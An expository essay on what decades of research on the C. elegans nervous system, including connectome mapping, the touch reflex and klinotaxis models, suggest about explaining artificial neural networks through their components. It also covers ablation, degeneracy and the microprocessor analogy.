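# What the worm C. elegans and its simulations show about explaining artificial neural networks by their components

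## The worm, the artificial network and the question that joins them

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long that lives in soil and rotting vegetation and feeds on bacteria. The adult hermaphrodite, the sex that most laboratories study, has 302 neurons. Since 1986, biologists have had a nearly complete map of the connections among these neurons, now called a connectome. They also know what many of the neurons do, but they still cannot predict everything the worm will do from its neurons and their connections.

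Some researchers are trying to explain artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, in a similar way, by finding a trained network's working parts and how they interact. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, while the worm has a few thousand connections, so the worm looks like an easier version of the same problem, and one that has already produced decades of results. People disagree about whether those results are a good or bad sign for explaining artificial networks.

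### A nervous system of 302 cells

The biologist Sydney Brenner chose the worm in the 1960s to learn how genes build a nervous system and how a nervous system produces behaviour. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, recounts that Brenner needed an animal with convenient genetics, some interesting behaviour and a nervous system small enough to describe down to the individual synapse. The fruit fly, with around 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex. Brenner thought that nobody could interpret a mutation's effect on behaviour without a structural description of the nervous system, though he did not expect that description to be enough.

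The neurons vary so little in number, position and shape between worms that each can have its own name. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, gave them short arbitrary names with extra letters for position, so that AVAL and AVAR are the left and right members of the class AVA. They sorted the 302 neurons into 118 classes by shape and connections. A laboratory that records from AVAL can therefore compare its results with those of a laboratory that destroyed AVAL in a different worm decades ago. About a third of the classes are sensory neurons, which respond to stimuli such as touch, smell or temperature. Motor neurons drive the muscles, and biologists call the rest interneurons.

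The worm's neurons connect through two kinds of junction. At a chemical synapse, one cell releases a transmitter that acts on the other, so the signal travels one way. A gap junction is a channel that carries electrical current directly between cells, and modellers usually assume the current can flow in both directions.

Neurons in a mammal's brain communicate mostly by action potentials, which are brief all-or-none spikes of voltage. Most of the worm neurons that physiologists have recorded instead give graded responses, in which the voltage rises and falls by degrees. The worm lacks the voltage-gated sodium channels that take part in mammalian spikes, and *Biophysical modeling of the whole-cell dynamics of C. elegans motor and interneurons* attributes its neurons' varied electrical behaviour to potassium and calcium currents. A few worm neurons do spike, including the smell neuron AWA and,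 according to *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials*, AVL and DVB, two motor neurons that drive the expulsion of waste.

### The wiring diagram and its gaps

To make the map, White and colleagues cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices through an electron microscope and traced each nerve fibre through some 8,000 prints. They had hoped a computer would do much of the tracing. It had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not do this, Emmons writes, so John White and the technician Eileen Southgate marked the prints by hand with coloured pens. The work took 15 years and identified about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle and 600 gap junctions. The team pieced the diagram together from several animals, so no single worm has exactly this wiring. One stretch of the midbody came from a male because they had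 no hermaphrodite slices of it.

A quarter of a century later Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, judged the published diagrams incomplete and inconsistent, and added new micrographs to the old ones. Their version covers 279 neurons, leaving out the 20 in the pharynx (the worm's feeding organ) and three that make no synapses with other neurons. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, which uses this dataset, counts 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. Many of the chemical synapses run in parallel between the same two cells, so they form 2,194 distinct connections. Varshney and colleagues warned that many gap junctions were probably still missing, because they are hard to see in conventionally prepared tissue.

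Researchers have since published more complete maps of both sexes, including the muscles. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, divided the network into ten communities of neurons that correspond to broad categories of behaviour, but noted that the functions of many neurons remain unknown. A single map may not represent every worm equally well. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, cite recent evidence that wiring varies between individuals, and say that researchers still disagree about how much.

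Even a perfect map of this sort would lack much of what determines the worm's activity. For one thing, a micrograph shows that one neuron contacts another, but Varshney and colleagues could not tell from it whether the first excites or inhibits the second. Modellers therefore guess from the transmitter that the first neuron releases. They commonly assume, for instance, that the 26 neurons that release GABA are inhibitory, although direct electrical evidence is mostly lacking.

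The map also lacks measurements of how strong each connection is, how fast it acts, and how a cell's own ion channels shape its response. Researchers often use the number of contacts as a proxy for strength, and Varshney and colleagues gave every contact equal weight whatever its apparent size. Haspel and colleagues endorse the view that, without the missing information, nobody can work out the activity of even two neurons from a wiring diagram.

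Some chemical signals also bypass synapses. White and colleagues cautioned in their original paper that some peptide transmitters act over a distance and would leave no contact visible under the microscope. The Transmitter has reported that such neuropeptides can pass on a signal within a second. Other substances, called neuromodulators, change how excitable neurons are and how well their synapses work. *Beyond the connectome* (2012) concludes that one anatomical map can therefore support different working circuits, depending on which modulators are present and what the animal is sensing.

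Neuroscientists have argued about how useful the diagram has been. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* quotes Anthony Movshon of New York University as saying that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything" and that there was no comprehensive model of how the worm produces its behaviour. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University replied that biologists learned much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours "through and with the connectome", which they consult for hypotheses before each experiment. These positions are compatible, because the connectome can help biologists explain particular behaviours even if it cannot by itself explain the whole animal.

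### Artificial neurons and simulated ones

An artificial neuron is a short piece of arithmetic. It takes some numbers as input, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

One common choice of *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose such a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1. It outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes the logical operation AND. If *f* were linear, any number of layers of these neurons, each feeding the next, could compute no more than a single layer could.

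Nobody writes the weights of a large network by hand. A training procedure adjusts them little by little so that the network's outputs on a great many examples improve. The developers end up with a system whose every weight they can read, and which they may nonetheless be unable to explain. (Language models also contain attention layers, which move information between different positions in a text, but these too consist of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps.)

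Bottom-up interpretation, which AI researchers call mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying its components and working out how they interact. A component can be a single neuron, a pattern of activity spread over many neurons, or a circuit, which is a small set of connected components that together carry out one task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on it. In ablation, for instance, they remove or silence a component and check whether behaviour changes, which worm biologists do with a laser. Top-down interpretation looks for patterns across many neurons at once, without first explaining each one.

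Simulations of the worm often represent each living neuron with something close to an artificial one. A unit is the smallest element that a model treats as a single thing, and a typical unit in a worm model has one changing voltage, a tendency to return to rest and a weighted sum of inputs from other units. Real worm neurons do more than this. The interneuron AIA, for example, partly resembles the AND neuron above. *Reliability of an interneuron response depends on an integrated sensory state* found that AIA responds reliably only when several sensory neurons supply it with coordinated signals. But these signals arrive through both chemical and electrical synapses, and AIA's membrane, unlike a plain weighted sum, is bistable, meaning that its voltage can settle at either of two levels. Haspel and colleagues add that a single worm neuron can keep separate signals in separate parts of itself,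 so even one unit per neuron may be too coarse.

The worm's 302 neurons are living cells, while a simulation of it may have 302 simple units. Such a simulation may be easy to analyse even if the worm is not. Comparing 302 living cells with the billions of weights in a language model is also less exact than the numbers make it look.

### Reproducing, predicting, explaining and controlling

Claims that someone has or has not "understood" the worm often run together four achievements.

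A model reproduces a behaviour if it does the same thing as the animal. A simulated worm that crawls in a lifelike wave reproduces crawling, but a film of a worm also does so in a trivial way. Reproduction on its own is weak evidence that the model works as the animal does, because many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour. Biologists call this degeneracy.

Prediction means correctly stating what will happen in a case that was not used to build the model, such as a new smell or a worm that has lost a neuron. This is a harder test, and it distinguishes between models that agree on the original behaviour. Haspel and colleagues include it in their standard for a successful simulation, which requires the model to match the worm across a range of conditions, stimuli and perturbations. They also warn that a statistical model can predict well within the range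 of its data and still have the causes wrong.

In bottom-up interpretation, explaining a behaviour means identifying which components produce it, what each contributes and why together they have that result. Haspel and colleagues treat prediction as a first step, after which researchers would run experiments on the simulation to interpret it in terms such as memory or decision-making, though they note that some neuroscientists count the ability to build a simulation as understanding. Interpretation is needed because a faithful simulation with thousands of fitted numbers could leave its makers about as puzzled as the animal did. An explanation can also be sound but allow only rough predictions. For example, someone may know why a worm backs away from a touch without being able to predict how far it will go.

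Controlling a system means getting it to behave as one wants, which may take very little knowledge of its parts. Anyone can make a worm move forward by stroking its tail with a fine hair, and a person can steer a chatbot with written instructions without looking at its weights. For practical purposes, people may care most about control, particularly if it still works in unfamiliar situations, where knowledge of the mechanism might help.

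### Two senses of emergence

People who doubt that the worm's neurons will explain its behaviour often say that the behaviour is emergent. In the broad sense, this means that it depends on how the parts interact and that no part produces it alone. For example, two neurons that inhibit each other can take turns being active. Neither could alternate by itself, but one can calculate that they will alternate, and how fast, from the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells.

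This is weak emergence, in which the behaviour follows from the parts and their interactions, even if the only way to derive it is to simulate them step by step. Strong emergence would mean that the behaviour does not follow from them even in principle, which would rule out any bottom-up derivation. People may still fail to derive weakly emergent behaviour in practice, either because they lack measurements or because the derivation is too long for anyone to follow. Nobody has yet derived the worm's behaviour from its wiring diagram, but the diagram omits so much that this failure is not evidence of strong emergence. Running an artificial network already derives its output from the weights and the input, so the practical difficulty there is to find an account short enough for a person to grasp.

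### Two inferences from the worm

The argument against bottom-up interpretation starts from the worm, which is about as favourable a case as biology offers. It has only 302 neurons, each of them named, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. After decades of work, they still cannot derive its whole behaviour from its components. Modern artificial networks are vastly larger, and nobody designed their internal organisation to be legible. By this reasoning, there is little reason to expect a method that has not succeeded on the small network to succeed on the large ones. Researchers would then do better to study overall patterns of activity and behaviour, or to use methods of control that don't require understanding the parts.

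The worm can also be used to argue for the opposite conclusion. Biologists have explained some of its behaviours neuron by neuron, and much of what holds them back elsewhere is that the map does not record the signs and strengths of connections, timing or chemical signals. Researchers with access to an artificial network have all the corresponding information. They can read every weight, record every neuron on every input, alter any component exactly and rerun the network from the same starting point. If poor access is the main reason the worm remains unexplained, its history gives little reason for pessimism about artificial networks, and its well-explained behaviours give some reason for confidence.

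## The touch reflex: a behaviour explained neuron by neuron

Gently stroking a worm's head with a hair makes it crawl backward, and stroking its tail makes it crawl forward. Biologists have traced this reflex from the neurons that detect the touch to the neurons that drive the muscles, and it is probably the best example of a worm behaviour explained by the worm's components. They worked out what the neurons do mainly by ablation. People who look for circuits in artificial networks also rely heavily on ablation, so it matters why it worked here and whether it would work as well elsewhere.

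### From a touch to a movement

Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, used electron micrographs to trace a pathway of six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons. They then killed the precursors of chosen neurons with a laser, so that the worms grew up without those neurons, and tested how the worms responded to touch. The main routes are these:

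| Place touched | Sensory neurons | First interneurons | Command interneurons | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front half | ALM (a pair), AVM | AVD | AVA | Backward |
| Back half | PLM (a pair) | PVC | AVB | Forward |

AVA and AVB are called command interneurons because AVA drives the motor neurons for backward crawling and AVB drives those for forward crawling. (The fifth pair of interneurons, LUA, lies in the tail.) The touch neurons also make chemical synapses onto interneurons for the opposite direction, and Chalfie and colleagues took these synapses to be inhibitory. If so, a touch on the head would promote backing through AVD and suppress forward movement through AVB.

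Worms without ALM and AVM no longer respond to a gentle touch on the head but still move forward when touched on the tail. Worms without PLM respond to a touch on the head but not on the tail. Together, these results rule out the possibility that the operation simply left the worms too sick to move. Killing AVA impairs backward crawling and killing AVB impairs forward crawling, whatever prompted the movement. AVA is therefore necessary for the touch response but not specific to touch.

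The sixth touch receptor, PVM, shows why recording a neuron's activity is not enough to establish its role in a behaviour. PVM responds to a gentle touch on the back half of the body, but *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* reports that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the escape. Someone who only recorded from PVM might well include it in the escape circuit.

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether activating the neuron is enough to cause the behaviour, biologists can use optogenetics, genetically modifying the neuron so that light switches it on or off. In *A high-throughput method to deliver targeted optogenetic stimulation to moving C. elegans* (2022), Liu, Kumar and colleagues modified the touch neurons this way and used a projector to shine red light on the heads or tails of crawling worms. Light on the head caused more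 reversals and light on the tail caused more forward sprints, as expected from the 1985 circuit.

They also tried 25 combinations of brightness at the two ends and collected 43,418 usable responses. The chance of a reversal depended mostly on the light at the head. Light on the tail increased the chance of a sprint, and light on the head reduced it about four times as strongly. One of their two modified strains fit the prediction less well, because light on its tail made sprints very slightly rarer. They suspect its neurons were less sensitive to light.

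### Predicting the signs of the connections

A tap on the side of the dish stimulates the front and back touch neurons together, so the worm gets conflicting signals, but it usually backs up. Wicks showed in *A circuit analysis of habituation in Caenorhabditis elegans* that this response is the outcome of two competing reflexes, one for each direction. If a biologist kills the right-hand ALM neuron, the worm is about as likely to speed forward as to back up, and if both ALM neurons are missing, it speeds forward most of the time. The outcome therefore seems to depend on how much input each reflex receives.

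To calculate the outcome, one needs to know which connections excite and which inhibit, and the wiring diagram does not include this. Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin (1996), in *A Dynamic Network Simulation of the Nematode Tap Withdrawal Circuit*, tried to infer the signs from behaviour. They simulated nine classes of neuron: those in the table and two more, the sensory neuron PVD and the interneuron DVA. Each unit *i* has a voltage *V*ᵢ that changes according to

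*C* d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = (*V*_rest − *V*ᵢ)/*R* + *I*_gap + *I*_syn + *I*_stim

Here *C* is the cell's capacitance and *R* its membrane resistance, so the first term on the right pulls the voltage back to rest. The other terms are the currents from gap junctions, chemical synapses and the tap. A gap junction with unit *j* contributes a current proportional to *V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ, which pulls the two voltages together. A chemical synapse contributes

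*n* *g*(*V*ⱼ) (*E*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of contacts in the wiring diagram and *g* is a conductance that rises smoothly with the sending cell's voltage. The sign of the connection enters through *E*ⱼ, the voltage toward which the synapse pulls the receiving cell. This is high for an excitatory synapse and low for an inhibitory one. The model then turns voltages into behaviour by adding up the difference between the two command neurons over time:

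tendency to reverse ∝ ∫ (*V*_AVA − *V*_AVB) d*t*

The worm reverses if the total is large and positive, speeds up if it is large and negative, and does neither if it is near zero.

If each of the nine classes of neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements of signs. Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin looked for arrangements that made the simulation behave like real worms, including worms that had lost particular neurons. They needed the ablation results because many arrangements could make an intact worm back up, but fewer could also give the right response after each loss.

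The resulting signs are predictions, as Wicks calls them, because they were inferred from behaviour by simulation and nobody measured them at the synapses. *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans* (Islam, DeFrancisco and colleagues, 2015) less accurately describes them as experimentally determined. Physiologists have since recorded inhibition between AVA and AVB, which fits the idea that the two commands compete.

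Even with the signs in place, the model does not determine what a given worm will do. In the experiments it was meant to match, 98% of intact worms reversed after a tap, but a few sped up or did not respond. A simulation with one fixed set of values can only produce the most common response. Islam and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the gap junctions made by three of the sensory neurons, using a method that bounds the model's behaviour over a range of values at once. With the same wiring and signs, they found some ranges that guaranteed a reversal, some that guaranteed acceleration and some that guaranteed no response. With one exception, the results also matched the trends in the ablation experiments.

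The circuit is small and well specified enough that engineers have reused it. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) uses it as a controller in reinforcement learning. This approach later led to small networks for steering cars.

### Habituation

If someone taps the dish repeatedly, the worm responds less and less, which biologists call habituation. A diagram of which neurons connect to which is the same before the first tap and after the thirtieth, so it cannot explain the change. The explanation must also include a lasting effect of earlier taps inside the components.

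Wicks made some progress by studying the forward and backward reflexes separately. Each habituates when the other is absent, and the decline in the full response is the sum of the two. Wicks also found at least two processes that depend on the interval between taps, one affecting how quickly the worm habituates and the other how it recovers.

It is harder to say where in the circuit the change happens. *Non-Associative Learning Representation in the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Hasani, Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) models it in two places. In one version, repeated taps altered the potassium channels of a sensory neuron, and the neuron's calcium signal shrank as it does in recordings from real worms. In the other, the taps altered the transmitter and receptors at a synapse, which also weakened the response downstream. The two changes could work together, and Hasani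 and colleagues suggest that synapses may complete the process or pass it on to the rest of the circuit. But either change can weaken the response (a case of degeneracy), so we cannot tell from the model which one the worm uses.

### The same touch in a turning worm

The worm's response also depends on what it is doing when touched. Liu, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal processing and context dependency in Caenorhabditis elegans response to mechanosensation*, tapped dishes of worms once a minute and classified their movements automatically, collecting 40,409 responses. The share of worms in fast reverse rose 14-fold just after a tap, but worms that were turning seemed to ignore it. Across about 37,000 taps, worms switched from one of the faster kinds of forward crawling to fast reverse 160 times, compared with 18 times in a similar number of control periods. Worms switched from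 turning to fast reverse 15 times after taps and 11 times in control periods, which is not a significant difference.

A worm's speed also affected its response. When Liu and colleagues activated the touch neurons with slowly brightening light, worms tended to slow down from whatever speed they were going, so fast worms became more likely to switch to a medium speed and slower worms became less likely to.

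They predicted these responses with a statistical model that contains no neurons. The model takes a weighted average of the recent stimulus and converts it into the probability of each movement. After they fitted it to randomly flickering light, it predicted the general trend of the worms' responses to a new pattern, though not every detail. These predictions are useful, but the model does not explain why turning worms behave differently.

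Turns are short and infrequent, so in the 2018 experiments only about 15 light stimuli of a given brightness happened to occur during one. In 2022 the same laboratory, led by Andrew Leifer at Princeton, built the projector system described above, which could detect the start of a turn and deliver the light automatically. With 9,776 usable stimuli, the researchers confirmed that turning makes a reversal less likely.

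Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Inhibitory feedback from the motor circuit gates mechanosensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*, then looked for the cause by activating neurons further along the pathway. Activating any of four classes of interneuron, AIZ, RIM, AIB and AVE, triggered reversals less often during a turn, but activating AVA made the worm reverse whether or not it was turning. The turn must therefore interfere with the signal before it takes effect at AVA. When the researchers silenced three classes of neuron involved in turning (SAA, RIV and SMB) just after a turn began, activating the touch neurons caused reversals about as often as it did in worms crawling forward. The whole study used 97,268 stimuli, 16,544 of them during turns. The researchers did not test AVD, the first interneuron in the classic pathway, because they had no genetic tool for targeting it alone.

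*An inhibitory acetylcholine receptor gates context-dependent mechanosensory processing in C. elegans* (Kumar, Sharma and Leifer, 2024) traced the effect to a receptor on RIM. Worms with a defective copy of the gene *lgc-47* reversed about as readily while turning as while crawling forward. Restoring the gene in RIM brought back the normal difference, but restoring it in AIB or AVA did not. A second gene, *acc-1*, gave the same result, and the two genes probably code for parts of one receptor.

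The researchers propose that SAA releases acetylcholine during a turn, which inhibits RIM and stops the touch signal from reaching AVA. The evidence for RIM's role is strong, but the evidence that SAA inhibits it is less direct. SAA has the right connections and transmitter and is active at the right time, but the researchers did not manipulate it on its own.

In this case, the reflex's dependence on context could still be explained by its parts, namely a few neurons and a receptor. Several of those neurons were not in the circuit that Chalfie and colleagues described, and biologists added them after testing the worm under new conditions. They may have to add more, since hunger and arousal, which can last for many minutes, also affect the response to touch.

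Other behaviours may not divide up as conveniently as the touch reflex. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models the neurons that switch the worm between forward and backward crawling. It warns that we cannot know in advance whether a small part of such an interconnected network makes sense in isolation. Its results suggest that much of the worm's apparently random switching is a response to inputs from many neurons. With the touch reflex, by contrast, the experimenter chooses the input, knows which cells receive it and can see the result within seconds.

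### Removing transistors from a processor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and game consoles, and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and checked whether each game still started.

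Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* was dedicated to that game.

This would be a mistake, because the processor has no parts for particular games. Each game is a list of instructions in memory, and the transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, such as adding two binary digits. Suppose that a transistor matters only when an addition carries a digit into a certain column, and that *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that does such an addition while starting up. Removing the transistor would stop only *Donkey Kong* among the three, but it would also stop a fourth game, or a spreadsheet, that needed the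 same operation. The ablation shows that *Donkey Kong* depends on the transistor under those conditions, but it doesn't show what the transistor does.

Some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal made no difference may still matter for instructions that the three games did not use. In other systems, removing a component may make no difference because a second one takes over, as researchers have found in language models.

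Researchers could look for such backups by removing components in pairs, but the number of experiments soon becomes very large. Haspel and colleagues think laboratories could stimulate the worm's neurons in every pairing, about 90,000 by their count. Counted the same way, the processor's transistors have about 12 million pairings.

Ablation worked better for the worm biologists for several reasons. The most important is probably that the worm detects gentle touch with a handful of specialised neurons, whereas no part of the processor is specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Chalfie and colleagues also knew how the neurons were connected, and they measured which way the worm moved after a touch in each place, which is more informative than whether a game starts. Later researchers could check their account by activating the same neurons.

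The worm's neurons further from the senses are more like the processor's components. AVA takes part in every kind of backward crawling, so someone who had only tested touches to the head might have called it a touch neuron.

It is fair to object to the comparison that a real investigator would go beyond listing which games fail when a transistor is removed, and would form a hypothesis about what the transistor does and design an experiment to test it. But Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor, and the standard analyses they tried did not recover the processor's organisation. Some transistors even appeared to be tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none has the job of detecting brightness.

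### Neuroscience methods on artificial networks

Artificial networks resemble brains more than a processor does, because they learn their tasks and spread the work over many simple units. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) therefore proposes using them to find out which of neuroscience's methods can be trusted.

The results Lindsay reviews are mixed. Neuroscientists have long assumed that a neuron that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus is important for processing it. Several studies of artificial networks found that this selectivity mattered much less than expected, and that strong selectivity could even accompany worse performance. Another common method compares networks by checking which inputs produce similar patterns of activity in each. Its results depended partly on features of the networks unrelated to how they worked.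 Analysing how activity changed over time gave more consistent insight into the computation.

Lindsay suggests judging a method by whether it leads to a hypothesis that survives further experiments. Leifer's group got from observing a turning worm to identifying a receptor on RIM in this way. Such experiments are far easier on an artificial network. Neuroscientists often attribute gaps in an explanation to a neuron they could not record or a chemical they could not measure. Missing measurements can't explain such gaps in an artificial network, so Lindsay thinks some of the blame will fall on the methods of analysis.

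## Steering toward salt: many different circuits, one behaviour

The bacteria that the worm eats release salt, and a hungry or well-fed worm will often crawl toward it. The worm swings its head from side to side as it crawls, so the salt level at its nose rises and falls with each swing. If one side is saltier, the worm gradually curves that way. Biologists call this klinotaxis. (The worm has a second strategy, klinokinesis, which consists of making sharp turns more often when conditions are getting worse.)

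When modellers began studying how the worm steers toward salt (klinotaxis), biologists had no neuron-by-neuron account of it like the one for the touch reflex. They knew the wiring but not the signs or strengths of the connections. Izquierdo and Lockery's 2010 model of the behaviour connected sensory neurons directly to motor neurons. Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, added interneurons from the connectome and used a computer to search for the unknown signs and strengths. The search found many circuits that steered about equally well.

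### Ten neurons from the wiring diagram

Izquierdo and Beer knew which neurons the circuit should begin and end with. Worms can still find salt after a laser has killed nearly all of the sensory neurons exposed to chemicals, as long as the pair called ASE survives, so the circuit should begin with ASE. It should end with the four SMB motor neurons, which control how widely the head swings.

Paths from ASE to SMB run through 88% of the worm's neurons, so Izquierdo and Beer had to choose which neurons to include between them. They kept only the paths with at most three connections, which left 23 neurons, and then dropped any connection with a single contact. This left two pairs of interneurons, AIY and AIZ. In the resulting ten-neuron circuit, signals travel from ASE to AIY to AIZ to SMB, and gap junctions join the left and right members of each interneuron pair. Experiments had already implicated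 both AIY and AIZ in klinotaxis, but Izquierdo and Beer did not use this to select them.

Each interneuron *i* in the model obeys

*τ*ᵢ d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ *z*ⱼ + Σₖ *g*ₖᵢ (*y*ₖ − *y*ᵢ) + *I*ᵢ

*z*ᵢ = *σ*(*y*ᵢ + *θ*ᵢ), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the neuron's voltage relative to rest. As in the tap model, the voltage returns to rest at a speed set by *τ*ᵢ. The quantity *z*ⱼ is the amount of transmitter that neuron *j* releases, which the function *σ* squashes to between 0 and 1. A positive weight *w*ⱼᵢ makes the connection excitatory, and a negative one inhibitory. The next sum is the gap-junction current, and *I*ᵢ is the input from ASE, which only AIY receives. The bias *θ*ᵢ sets the range of voltages over which the neuron's output changes. If *θ*ᵢ is −10, for example, the output stays very close to zero as the voltage moves between −1 and 1.

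The left ASE neuron, ASEL, responds to rises in salt and the right one, ASER, to falls. The model computes both responses by subtracting the average salt level over one short interval from the average over the next. SMB neurons have a similar equation, but each also feeds back onto itself and receives a sine wave with a period of 4.2 seconds, the time a worm takes for one full swing on a dish. The wave is reversed for the neurons on the belly side. Because this wave supplies the crawling rhythm, the model does not explain how the worm produces it.

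The body is even simpler than the neurons. It is a single point that moves at 0.022 centimetres per second, and its direction *μ* changes in proportion to the difference between the outputs of the back (dorsal) and belly (ventral) motor neurons:

d*μ*/d*t* = *w*_muscle (Σ *z*_dorsal − Σ *z*_ventral)

### Searching for the missing numbers

The model had 20 unknown numbers, including the weights, the biases and the lengths of the two sensory intervals. Izquierdo and Beer searched for good values with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 60 random sets of values, ran a simulated worm with each, and produced 60 new sets by favouring the better ones, combining them and altering them slightly. It repeated this for 300 generations.

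The score for each worm was its chemotaxis index,

CI = 1 − (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*)/*h*(0) d*t*

where *h*(*t*) is the worm's distance from the saltiest point at time *t*. Each worm started 4.5 centimetres away, facing a random direction, and had 500 seconds to crawl. Its fitness was the average over 50 trials. A worm that stayed where it started would score 0. One that went straight to the salt at full speed would arrive after about 205 seconds and, if it stayed there, score about 0.80.

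Izquierdo and Beer ran the whole search 100 times and analysed the 27 resulting circuits that scored at least 0.75, which is close to the ceiling. Seventeen runs failed to reach 0.5. The parameters of the analysed circuits varied widely, even where the worms' paths were very similar. *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk*, which used a different choice of neurons from the connectome, reports a similar result, with 108 successes among 300 evolved models.

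### How the simulated worm steers

ASE responds only to changes in salt over time, so its signal alone does not give the direction of the salt. The signal's effect on steering depends on where the head is in its swing when the signal arrives.

A motor neuron's output follows an S-shaped curve, and the sine wave drives the neuron back and forth along it. In the evolved circuits, when the dorsal neuron of a pair is on the steep part of the curve, the ventral one is on a flat part, where extra input makes little difference. Half a cycle later, their positions are reversed. A signal from AIZ reaches both equally but mostly changes the output of whichever is on the steep part. In all 27 circuits, a rise in salt reduces the difference between dorsal and ventral outputs, so the worm turns less sharply, and a fall does the opposite. The effect lasts about one sweep of the head from one side to the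 other.

If the salt rises when the head is halfway through a sweep toward the belly side, the next turn toward the back will be weaker than usual, so the worm's path veers toward the belly side, where the salt was rising. If the rise comes at the far end of a sweep, it weakens parts of both turns about equally and the worm keeps its heading. Each correction changes what the worm senses on its next sweep, and it keeps correcting until it points up the salt slope, with neither side saltier than the other.

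Steering in the model is thus emergent in the weak sense. It depends on a loop in which the network moves the body, the movement changes the salt concentration at the nose, and that change affects the network. Someone who studied the ten simulated neurons without the body could learn how they respond to salt, but not why those responses steer the worm toward it. With the body included, one can follow the derivation of the steering on paper.

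Izquierdo and Beer interrupted the feedback loop between the simulated worm's movement and what it sensed. They gave the worm a single step up or down in salt at different points in its swing, recorded every unit, blocked gap junctions and silenced neurons one at a time. In one of the best circuits, the left AIY neuron responded to small changes in either direction, while the right AIY responded only to large rises. The right AIZ neuron receives its only chemical input from the right AIY, but it also responded to falls because the gap junction carried the signal from the left AIZ.

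In all 27 circuits, silencing either AIZ neuron substantially harmed steering. Silencing one AIY neuron severely harmed steering in most circuits, but a few still worked without one.

Like real worms, the simulated worms also turned more strongly when the salt gradient across their path was steeper. The search had rewarded them only for getting close to the salt, so this similarity is some evidence that the model uses the worm's strategy. It is weaker evidence about the interneurons, because the 2010 model behaved in much the same way without any.

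### Reversing two signs

A circuit with one middle unit is enough to show how different numbers can give identical behaviour. Let its output be

output = *w*₂ · tanh(*w*₁*x*)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−*a*) = −tanh(*a*). If *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 2 and the input *x* is 1, the middle unit's activity is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and the output is about 1.52. Now reverse both signs, so that *w*₁ = −1 and *w*₂ = −2. The middle unit's activity becomes −0.76, but the output is (−2)(−0.76) ≈ 1.52 again. The same is true for every input. No experiment that only compares inputs with outputs can distinguish the two circuits, however many inputs it tries.

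Ablation helped Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin to choose among signs in the tap circuit, but it would not help here, since setting the middle unit to zero makes both outputs zero. Recording the middle unit once would settle the question. So would activating it: adding 0.1 to its activity raises the first circuit's output to about 1.72 and lowers the second's to about 1.32. (The worm model uses *σ* instead of tanh. One can reverse signs in the same way there, but must also adjust the biases.)

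Something similar happened in the klinotaxis model. Hironaka and Sumi, in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, repeated the searches in two versions. One left all the signs free. The other forced the connection from AIY to AIZ to be inhibitory, because physiologists had since found that it is. The best circuits from the two searches compare as follows:

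| Search | ASER to AIY | AIY to AIZ | AIZ when salt falls | Chemotaxis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs free | Excitatory | Inhibitory | Less active | 0.855 |
| AIY to AIZ forced to be inhibitory | Inhibitory | Inhibitory | More active | 0.877 |

Both simulated worms steer well by adjusting their turns in the same way, but when the salt concentration falls, AIZ responds in opposite ways in the two circuits. A biologist who trusted the first model would be wrong about what AIZ does and could not discover the mistake from the worm's path.

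*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that neurons with very different internal settings can behave alike in isolation but respond to the same change in different, unpredictable ways. A treatment or control signal that works on one circuit may therefore fail on another that seemed equivalent.

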